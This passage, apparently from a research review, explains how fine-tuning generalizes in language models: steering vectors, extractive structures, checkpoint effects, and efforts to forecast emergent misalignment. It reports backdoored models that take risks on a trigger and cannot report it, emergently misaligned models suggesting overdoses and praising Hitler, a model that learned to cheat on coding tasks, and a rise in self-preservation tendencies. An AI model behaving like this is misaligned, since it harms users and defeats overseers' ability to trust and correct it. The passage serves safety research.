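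The same problem affects attempts to train the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning enabled a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts it had not met in training, with no false alarms. Those scores show that the model's reports depended on its internal states and carried information about their content. But Filan had pointed out that if researchers train a model to report whether a particular neuron is active, they may only be connecting that neuron to the word "yes". Naming concepts that weren't in the training requires a more general connection, though the fine-tuning could have created that too.

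## Why some of these inferences succeed and others fail

Training on each document adjusts the same weights, and the adjustments add up. A network may therefore learn something that no single document requires. The argument from separate documents doesn't account for this because it is based only on what each document rewards on its own.

### One change that serves many documents

Suppose 1,000 documents each give one output of a function $f$, which adds 14 to its input. A network could store the 1,000 outputs separately, or it could learn the rule that $f$ adds 14, which would improve its predictions on all of them. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) explains why training might favor learning the rule.

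For each example, training computes a gradient, which tells it how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. It then adds the gradients together. Take two examples, $a$ and $b$, and split each gradient into a part specific to that example and a part that both have in common:

$$g = g_a + g_b = (g_{a_1} + g_{ab}) + (g_{b_1} + g_{ab}) = g_{a_1} + 2g_{ab} + g_{b_1}$$

When the gradients from two training documents share a component, that component counts twice in their sum, $g$. With 1,000 documents that share it, it would count 1,000 times, while a change that stores one output would count once. A small training step lowers the total loss by about $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If $m$ gradients of equal length are perpendicular to one another, $\lVert g \rVert^2$ is $m$ times its value for a single example. If they all point the same way, it is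 $m^2$ times that value, so the loss falls much faster.

Chatterjee tested this idea by scrambling some of the labels used to train a small network to classify handwritten digits. The network learned the correctly labeled digits first and memorized the mislabeled ones later. Applying this result to language models is an extrapolation. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) also argues that the reasoning holds only at the very start of training, because a few difficult examples later dominate the gradient. The small networks of Zhang and colleagues are another problem for this account, since they began to combine facts long after memorizing their training questions.

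Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, proved a related result for a network with one attention layer. Suppose the training data state that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. In a simplified version of their problem, each column below holds a person's weights, for Alice and then Raul. The top row is for Paris and the bottom row for French:

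$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The training data do not determine $x$, the weight that links Raul to French. If training keeps the sum of the squared weights small, $x$ becomes 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. If training keeps the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) small, $x$ becomes 1. The two columns are then identical, so one pattern describes both people and the nuclear norm is 2, compared with about 2.24 for $x = 0$.

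An attention layer normally contains two matrices that the network multiplies together. Huang and colleagues proved that, with the attention pattern held fixed, training the two matrices separately favors a small nuclear norm. Merging them into one matrix before training favors a small sum of squares, even though the merged version can represent the same functions. In their experiment, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices inferred the missing facts, so the difference came from how the network was built and trained.

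The researchers also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. After learning where a person lived, the models ranked the right language almost first among ten candidates. But most of them also learned invented associations, such as one between the country a person lives in and the programming language they use. Four example people per pair could be enough for a model to learn the association. The same tendency can therefore produce both correct inferences and false ones, which the researchers call hallucinations.

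### Fine-tuning as a steering vector

The work on $f$ and on Alice and Raul explains why training might favor a shared change, but not what that change looks like in a large model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (July 2025), Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for it in the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. They used four tasks from earlier experiments: consistently risky or safe choices, risky choices triggered by a backdoor, coded cities, and named functions.

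The researchers first compared training LoRA adapters in every layer with training an adapter in a single layer. On the three tasks without a backdoor, the best single-layer adapter did as well or better. On the cities and functions tasks, training adapters in every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because the adapters overfitted the training data. This fits the idea that a shared change is more likely when a network has less room to memorize.

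They then compared the vectors that the single-layer adapter added to the network's activations at 20 token positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the pairs scored close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding a single direction, whatever the text was about.

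To test whether the direction causes the effect, the researchers removed the adapter and added the direction by itself. On the function task, this produced out-of-context reasoning in the early layers, though less reliably than the adapter had. They also trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or beat the adapters on all three tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared, which is much like giving that name a new meaning.

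To explain these results, Wang, Engels and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the original model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushes the activations toward that representation. The risk task provides some direct support. When they compared the vector for safe choices with the model's output vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". The vector for Tokyo, however, matched no recognizable words.

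Another test counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. The researchers subtracted the activations for a code name from those for the real city or function. Adding this difference worked well in early layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But the vectors learned in training pointed in very different directions from it, and they differed from each other when training started from different random values. Byrnes could still be right that fine-tuning connects a name to a known idea, but there appear to be many ways to make the connection.

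The backdoor task gave a different result. Both adapters and steering vectors taught the model to take risks only when the trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. But neither enabled the model to report the backdoor, and its answers were worse than the original model's. A constant vector can produce behavior that depends on a trigger because it can change which earlier tokens the network attends to. When the researchers restored the original attention queries, the backdoor stopped working, though they call this evidence preliminary.

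They did not test the coins, parities, reversed facts or chains of two invented facts. Their results show that a steering vector is enough to produce several of the successes in one model, but not that every such success works this way.

### Why behavior and self-description change together

A steering vector changes the activations that many later parts of the network use. As an approximation, suppose the network's preference for a risky option depends on the activations $h$ through a set of weights $w_c$. When someone asks the model to describe itself, its preference for the word "bold" depends on the activations $h'$ through another set, $w_s$. Adding a vector $v$ gives:

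$$w_c \cdot (h + v) = w_c \cdot h + w_c \cdot v, \qquad w_s \cdot (h' + v) = w_s \cdot h' + w_s \cdot v$$

Fine-tuning on choices rewards only an increase in $w_c \cdot v$. But pretraining text often describes risk-takers as bold, so $w_c$ and $w_s$ may point in partly similar directions. If they do, a $v$ that increases $w_c \cdot v$ will probably increase $w_s \cdot v$ too, and the model will then describe itself as bold without any training on self-descriptions. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ were unrelated, the model's choices could change while its self-description stayed the same.

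Bozoukov and colleagues found that their vectors for risk and for insecure code worked poorly on each other's task. The cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector were between −0.27 and 0.19, and when they removed the code directions from the risk vectors, at least 92% of the answers were still self-aware. Each vector therefore seems to have changed the self-description because it carried information about that particular behavior.

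A vector that changes both choices and self-descriptions is the kind of common cause that Betley and colleagues mentioned, but the model may also observe its own choices.

A vector could also affect unrelated prompts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes that when a model represents two prompts similarly, fine-tuning shifts its activations similarly on both, and that making the prompts less similar during fine-tuning reduces the unwanted transfer. This may be why the risk-trained model described Alice as a risk-taker until its training included cautious people, but nobody has tested this on the Alice experiment.

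A steering vector may also be limited to what the model can already do. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that steering vectors improved scores on math problems nearly as much as training all the weights. The researchers' working assumption is that a vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones, and their results fit that assumption but do not prove it.

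### Facts that a model knows but cannot build on

If fine-tuning relies on existing concepts, new facts should be easier to infer when the model represents the relevant concept in a convenient form. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that models already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each answer with a random animal name, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned models on statements linking some places to animals, without mentioning continents.

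Researchers trained a model to link Paris to "crab", then asked it about Munich, which was not in the training data. To answer correctly, the model had to use the fact that both cities are in Europe. The researchers tested 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned the training examples perfectly, so any failure on the new places was a failure to generalize.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the original answer from the model's activations for each name. The classifier could use only weighted sums of 16 numbers that summarized the activations, so it succeeded only when the information was easy to extract. Across relations, its accuracy relative to a simple baseline correlated strongly with how well the model generalized after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlations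 stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for the number of examples and answers, how often the names occurred in pretraining text, and how well the model recalled the original relation.

Even the mistakes followed this pattern. When a model assigned Munich the label for Asia, the classifier was more likely than the model's own recall to have ranked Asia highly. Mehri and Schütze conclude that a model can know a fact without being able to learn new things from it. But they did not change how easy the facts were to extract, so their study shows a strong correlation, not a cause.

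This also suggests why repeated descriptions failed in the 2023 chatbot experiment. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on invented biographies until it predicted the first token of each fact with at least 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people. Its accuracy on the other half was close to zero, although it had seen each person 1,350 times. Training on more varied biographies greatly improved that accuracy. Paraphrasing may likewise have helped GPT-3 store the chatbot descriptions in a form it could use, but Berglund and colleagues did not look inside the model to check.

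### Structures that extract new facts

A steering vector can link a code name to Tokyo, but the network still has to connect Tokyo to Japanese food. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) divides this process into three parts. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks what language people in his city speak.

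1. Upstream components process the question and pass on a representation of "John Doe".
2. Informative components, whose weights changed during fine-tuning, use it to retrieve "Tokyo".
3. Downstream components use "Tokyo" to produce "Japanese".

Fine-tuning needs to change only the informative components, because pretraining has already built the others. Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers. The new fact came first in some chains, as with John Doe, and second in others, as when a model learned the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city containing a certain temple. The researchers kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning and recorded the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 is best.

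| Layers kept fixed | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the new facts whenever some layers could change. But it could use a new fact in the first step of a two-step inference only if the early layers had changed, and in the second step only if the late layers had. This matches the order in which a network would use the two facts. It also shows that a model can recall a fact perfectly without having stored it where a later inference can use it.

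*Dynamic Weight Grafting* found a similar division by adding selected weights from a fine-tuned model to the original one. Information learned in fine-tuning could enter while the network processed a person's name, or at the last position before the answer. Either route was sometimes enough by itself, but in other cases the model needed both.

Feng and colleagues also explain how pretraining could build the extraction machinery. Suppose the network has already stored where John Doe lives before it is trained on a statement about what language people speak there. Training can then lower the loss by making the network memorize the new statement or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the statement about the language comes first, there is no stored fact to derive it from. They therefore predict that the order of the training data matters, even when the documents are the same.

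To test this, the researchers invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and paired cities with animals. For example, if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on facts followed by their implications, on implications followed by facts, or on a mixture. In every case, the models learned all the training statements. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the corresponding animals.

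As predicted, OLMo-7b did much worse when all the implications came first. It still improved a little, so some other mechanism must also have contributed. Experiments with Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 also supported the effect.

In another test, the researchers took a model trained only on the facts and calculated how its weights changed when it also learned the implications. They added this change to the weights of a model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the correct new implication improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control. The weight change therefore contained a reusable way to derive implications, although it also transferred some of the original implications.

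The order of the training data alone can't explain why models failed to join two invented facts, because their training data mixed facts with examples of the conclusions. The small networks suggested another explanation, that the models lacked practice at the second step. The "dax" experiment fits this explanation because it linked new people to the same cities as before. Feng and colleagues also found that success depended on the learning rate, so a failure at one setting may be weak evidence about what a model can learn.

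### Training only the new words

Fine-tuning normally changes many weights, so it can be hard to tell whether the model learned to make an inference during fine-tuning or could already make it. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), an earlier version of *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept every existing weight fixed, added new symbols to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent those symbols.

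Each training question asked the models to say yes or no to whether a relation, such as "equals" or "is less than", held between two symbols. Given only the minimum information needed, the models mostly reproduced the proportions of yes and no answers in the training data. Llama, for example, had mostly learned to answer yes. It correctly said that $a < c$ followed from $a < b$ and $b < c$ at least 97% of the time, but said that $b < a$ was false only 1% of the time.

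With more varied examples, Llama's average accuracy across all tests rose to 65%, against a baseline of 49%, and Mistral's rose to 60%. Results were uneven for the two properties most relevant to joining and reversing facts.

| Test, with varied examples | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of equality | 62% to 72% | 40% to 49% |
| Transitivity of equality | 45% to 57% | 45% to 52% |
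| Transitivity of order | 55% to 90% | 52% to 94% |

The ranges cover symbols at different distances from each other in the training statements. On questions about order, both models did best on symbols that were far apart. If they had answered by linking neighboring statements one at a time, distant pairs should have been harder. When Shaki and colleagues averaged Llama's embeddings over several runs, they found the symbols arranged in order along a curve, much like the model's embeddings of ordinary numbers. With this arrangement, the model could compare the symbols' positions directly.

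This result suggests that training had already combined the statements, one of the two possibilities Evans raised in 2023. The published version of the paper also concludes that the main reasoning seems to happen during training. The result supports the shared-explanation account too, because one position for each symbol helps answer many questions about it.

Shaki and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", and that their success with symmetry shows small models can avoid it. Their questions contained both symbols, whereas the test on invented celebrities required the model to produce a missing name. And Mistral did well on symmetry with the minimum information but failed with more varied examples.

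### The same fine-tuning at different checkpoints

Most of these experiments used a finished model, but the result may depend on when its pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. They found that the models repeatedly switched between following shallow patterns and generalizing, even while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed steady.

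In one test, the prompt contained addition and subtraction problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In another test, the model read biographical facts about Hitler without his name. Its accuracy at identifying him held steady at about 90%, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints.

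The researchers then fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same data for coded cities, named functions and insecure code. Out-of-context reasoning appeared at some checkpoints and weakened or disappeared at others. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the switches. The switches also appeared in the models' probabilities, so they did not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the switching without removing it. Larger models generalized more often but still switched on harder tasks.

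The cause is less certain. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general methods compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued pretraining on data chosen to encourage one method or the other, and the model adopted the intended behavior on the subtraction and addition test. For fine-tuning, they only conjecture that the representations fine-tuning relies on break and recover.

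The alignment between different examples' gradients, which is central to Chatterjee's account, was strongly related to generalization on some tasks but not on others, and the relationship could be positive in one layer and negative in another. These tests used prompting rather than fine-tuning, but they are a reason not to treat aligned gradients as a reliable sign that a model will generalize.

### The cases compared

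The clearest successes involve conclusions that a model could already represent, such as a famous city or a tendency to take risks. Being able to represent a conclusion is not enough, however, since Qwen did not connect favorite sports teams with regional politics in the expected way. The number of documents also predicts success poorly. About 200 bird names changed GPT-4.1's persona, while 6,000 examples only slightly helped GPT-3.5 identify two unnamed functions. Models usually failed to recall facts in the reverse of the direction they were trained on, although they could invert simple functions by calculation.

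The table's judgments about whether a model already had the relevant concept are based on what the model could do before fine-tuning. "Tested" means that researchers intervened on the proposed mechanism or training condition, though they may not have ruled out every alternative.

| Case | Existing concept? | Supporting documents | Trained direction? | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
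| Chatbot follows its description | Mostly | 300 wordings per chatbot | Yes | 37% on average | Varied wording helps: tested. It makes the fact easier to extract: conjecture |
| Invented fact asked in reverse | No | 30 wordings per fact | No | No better than chance | Training leaves the backward link unchanged: conjecture |
| Two invented facts joined | No | 30 wordings per fact | Yes | No better than chance | The second step lacks practice: tested in small networks, conjecture here |
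| Invented fact joined to a familiar one | Yes, for the second fact | The invented fact and pretraining text | Yes | About 20% | Extractive structures: tested on similar questions |
| City known by its distances | Yes | About 5,000 per city | Yes | Named correctly 56% of the time | Steering vector: tested. Reuse of the known concept: conjecture |
| Named function | Yes | 96,000 for 19 functions | Yes | Most simple functions defined correctly | Steering vector: tested. Reuse of the known concept: conjecture |
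| Coin bias of 70% or 80% | Yes | 1,500 per coin | Yes | A small but detectable difference | Shared change: conjecture |
| Two unnamed functions | Yes | 6,000 | No name to recall from | Slightly above the baseline | The learning stays tied to the prompt format: conjecture |
| Parity variables | Yes | 32,000 for eight variables | Yes | 80% probability on the correct value | Shared change: conjecture |
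| Model describes its insecure code | Yes | 6,000 in one dataset | Yes | Often accurate | Steering vector: tested. Observation of its own behavior: conjecture |
| Model names its backdoor trigger | No | Every example with the trigger | No | Failed after ordinary fine-tuning | Backward recall: tested by adding reversed examples, which helped large models |
| Persona from archaic bird names | Yes | 208 | Yes | Broad change in GPT-4.1 | Shared change toward a known persona: conjecture |
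| Politics from favorite teams | Yes | About 100 | Yes | No clear political lean | No connection to political views: conjecture |

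## How well people and models predict the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the results. An explanation is more useful if it lets someone predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance. The best-known effect that researchers failed to predict is emergent misalignment, which Evans's group reported in February 2025.

The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure-code data from its self-awareness experiments, about 6,000 examples in which the users seemed to be novices, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, the model sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose Hitler and other leading Nazis. In the interview with Filan, Evans discussed misalignment rates of about 6% on questions the group had fixed in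 advance and about 20% on eight questions that brought out the behavior more often. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples.

Researchers discovered the effect by accident, after the model rated its own alignment as low. Evans was skeptical at first, because heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model incoherent elsewhere, and some of its random answers would look misaligned. A control model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers at most 1% or 2% of the time. The effect also mostly disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

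Evans tentatively suggests that training makes malicious code more likely, and that making the assistant more malicious in general is one way to do this. Pretraining text contains many characters who are bad in many ways, but few who sabotage Python code and are otherwise kind. Once the model reliably writes insecure code, further training on the same data changes it little, which could be why most of its other answers stay normal.

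### The survey taken before publication

Before releasing the paper, the group surveyed AI researchers who did not know the results. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real results and other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. According to Evans's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Emergent Misalignment*, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans.

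This design was better than Evans's informal poll about *Connecting the Dots*, because the respondents could not tell which outcomes had occurred. It also gave Evans an answer to people who said online that the result was obvious. He called it "a little survey" in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His accounts of it leave out how many people took part, how the group chose them and how they rated the outcomes that had not occurred.

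The missing ratings matter most because, if respondents found nearly everything on the list surprising, they may just have doubted that narrow fine-tuning has strong effects. A surprise rating is also less informative than a probability, since people who gave an outcome a 10% chance and people who gave it a 0.1% chance might both call it very surprising.

Respondents could also have expected some broader harm without expecting praise for Hitler. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless-looking data, could make a model comply with dangerous requests. But when Evans's group trained a model to comply with such requests, it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, so predicting compliance would not have meant predicting those answers. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, posting as Teortaxes, who would have expected a general loss of ability and a tendency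 to volunteer hacks in coding tasks. Another commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. Mowshowitz gives him only a little credit, because Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways.

The survey is therefore good evidence that the result was not obvious to the people who answered, but measuring how well researchers predict the effects of fine-tuning would require many questions with known outcomes.

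### Forecasting changes in 24 traits

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested AI models and statistical methods, but not people, on many such questions. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues chose 24 traits, including risk-taking, cooperation, narcissism and claiming to be sentient. They increased one trait at a time and measured the change in the other 23. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model on 50 sample answers that displayed the trait.

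They did this with Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. The researchers then stretched the ends of the scale, so that changes near 0 and 100 would count properly, and divided by the trait's usual spread. If $z_B$ is the resulting score for trait $B$, the side effect of training for trait $A$ is:

$$S(A \to B) = z_B(\text{after training for } A) - z_B(\text{before})$$

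Each forecast's score was its rank correlation with the measured side effects. Suppose training a model to take risks changes five other traits, and two people predict how the changes will rank, from the largest increase to the largest decrease. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Trait | Measured rank | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power-seeking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
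| Sycophancy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuroticism | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Honesty | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If $d_i$ is the difference between the measured and forecast ranks of trait $i$, and there are $n$ traits without ties, the rank correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 6 for the first forecast and 14 for the second, which gives correlations of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the ten pairs of traits, the first forecast puts eight in the right order and the second puts six. Random guessing would average five pairs in the right order and a correlation of 0. Rank correlation measures only order, so a forecast can have a high correlation and still be wrong about the size of every change.

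Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt telling the model to display the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best result | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
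| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Results from other models best predicted the effects of fine-tuning, but getting them requires fine-tuning those models first. Testing a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, takes much less compute.

The forecast in the third row of the table did as well as the system prompts, even though it ignores which trait the researchers trained and assumes only that the model will change as it usually does. Much of the side effect was a general drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid the training that had turned it into an assistant. If related models drift in similar ways, some of the 0.71 may come from this shared drift rather than from the effects of particular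 traits.

Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules when it made its forecasts, but it had no results from the experiments. It worked from ten sets of instructions, some based on a theory and some leaving the method open. In one set, it had to assume that a model infers a hidden persona or policy from the fine-tuning examples, as in out-of-context reasoning. No theory led to clearly better forecasts than letting Claude choose its own method. Its best forecasts were about as good as assuming that every run would look like fine-tuning on neutral data.

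When the models predicted whether a trait of their own would rise, fall or stay about the same, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. They reasoned in writing before answering, and some prompts showed them samples of the training data. Claude is a far more capable forecaster than a 9-billion-weight model, so its higher score does not rule out some self-knowledge in the smaller models. A two-model test like the one by Binder and colleagues could help show whether they have any.

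Predictions based on sensible theories were sometimes badly wrong. Training for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on the study's scale. Training a model to claim sentience raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Sample answers written to display one trait also usually contain hints of others, so some apparent side effects may come directly from the training examples. The study does not establish how predictable the effects could be, because a better forecaster might have spotted those hints.

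### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues gave forecasters the narrower task of estimating the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make one kind of misbehavior more common. Their benchmark covers 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. Some datasets were harmless, some taught one bad habit in one subject, and others mixed bad examples into ordinary training data.

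To determine which predictions were right, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misbehavior, before and after fine-tuning. Each question had one misaligned option. They counted a case as positive if the model chose that option significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally produce in the same model. The second condition excludes the kind of general drift that Hunter and colleagues found.

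They held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for testing. Each of the 426 test cases paired a stronger model with unfamiliar data, much as a developer has to judge a new model from experience with older ones. Misbehavior increased in 95 cases (22%), so a forecaster who always predicted no increase would be right 78% of the time.

The main score, AUROC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the forecaster rated increased misbehavior as more likely in a randomly chosen case where it occurred than in a randomly chosen case where it did not, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

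| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Specialized system that rates the training data | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four ratings | 0.785 |
| Leading models shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Past frequency of each kind of misbehavior | 0.713 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Leading models prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Target models predicting themselves | 0.448 |

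Another baseline, a majority vote, predicted an increase if more than half of the 12 weaker models had shown one after training on the same dataset. When no such results existed, it used the overall frequency. The specialized system beat this baseline without using real results from the dataset in question.

The system starts with an AI agent that samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns. A second model rates how coherently the data push toward each kind of misbehavior. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the past frequency of the misbehavior ($\alpha$), the rating for that misbehavior ($\gamma$), the dataset's highest rating for any misbehavior ($B$), and how often the target model chose the misaligned option before training ($b$). After rescaling each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the forecast probability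 $\hat p$ is given by:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

A case that is average in every respect gets a forecast of 12%. If both ratings of the data are one standard deviation higher, the forecast rises to 48%. The two ratings are nearly duplicates, with a correlation of 0.97, and removing $\gamma$ barely changes the accuracy. The negative weight on $\gamma$ therefore does not mean that a stronger push toward a behavior makes that behavior less likely.

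The largest weight is on $B$, which is consistent with emergent misalignment, where a dataset that teaches one bad habit often increases several others. The formula contains very little information about the target model. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single dataset, the ratings of the data did not improve the forecasts. They describe the system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. It does not predict how one model's response will differ from that of other models, which is where self-knowledge might have helped.

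The target models' own forecasts were slightly worse than chance. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general. Both studies found self-prediction to be the weakest or nearly the weakest method, but neither separated a model's access to its own workings from its forecasting skill. Predicting the effects of its own fine-tuning would also require a model to predict how an update will change its weights, which is harder than predicting its next output.

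Good rankings did not always come with good probabilities. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the misbehavior increased and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 25%, roughly the frequency in the training cases, would score 0.174. The specialized system scored 0.134, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same four ratings, scored 0.206. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the specialized system, but a developer who took its probabilities literally would have done better by always forecasting 25%.

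Multiple-choice answers are only a stand-in for how a model behaves in long conversations. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky examples from ordinary training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4.1, though, removing the same number of examples at random worked better on those questions than using the forecasts. In conversations of up to 30 turns with an AI auditor, the filtered models showed no clear advantage over models trained on all the data.

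### Hindsight and missing denominators

A method can be scored on 426 cases because someone recorded the failures as well as the successes. Most evidence about what researchers expected has no such record. People tend to report surprise after learning the outcome, when they may misremember what they thought before. Some people exaggerate how obvious a result was, while authors have reason to stress how unexpected it was.

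Researchers are more likely to publish a strange generalization than the many fine-tuning runs that did what everyone expected. Suppose a researcher considers 20 independent outcomes and correctly gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If a paper reports only an outcome that happened, the researcher's forecast looks bad. Published surprises therefore cannot show how often researchers are wrong unless someone also counts the expected results and the experiments that found nothing.

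Failures are also harder to find in the literature than successes, although the reversal curse and Terry's experiment on sports teams are exceptions. Out-of-context reasoning may therefore look more reliable than it is. Treutlein and colleagues reported how many of the tasks they tried had worked, but few other papers do.

A forecast also needs a fixed definition of success, and later work suggests that emergent misalignment did not have one. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, then asking it 8 open-ended questions 150 times each. Of the 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. A second dataset, of scatological preferences, produced a rate of 4.5%. These rates are close to the 6% for insecure code, but they are not directly comparable because the models and judges differed. Still, they suggest that a low rate of misaligned answers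 after unusual fine-tuning is weak evidence of a malicious persona unless the rate in a matched control is much lower.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviors changed, and that the rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the questions. If predictions are scored against a single misalignment rate, "more deception" and "more harmful advice" could both be counted as correct even if only one had increased.

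*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the models' misalignment almost immediately. Most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the training responses, so a forecast of quick recovery would have looked correct largely because of that difference. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

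The 2025 result is still important. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans described a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning and then developed unrelated bad behaviors. He also said that Anthropic had used internal models, trained to answer even harmful requests, without realizing that they had become somewhat misaligned. The second case is more a failure to notice than a failure to predict, but a recorded prediction might have prompted someone to check.

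### Making better forecasts of self-knowledge

Neither forecasting study covered whether a model could describe a behavior it had learned, so applying their results to self-knowledge is an extrapolation. The most useful finding is probably that results from related models help predict how a new one will behave. Before predicting whether a new model will report a hidden habit, a researcher can train an older or smaller one on the same examples and ask it. Even one such test may help a lot, because when Chen and colleagues showed leading models the results from weaker ones, the first result produced most of the improvement in the models' predictions, and showing more than about seven did not help further.

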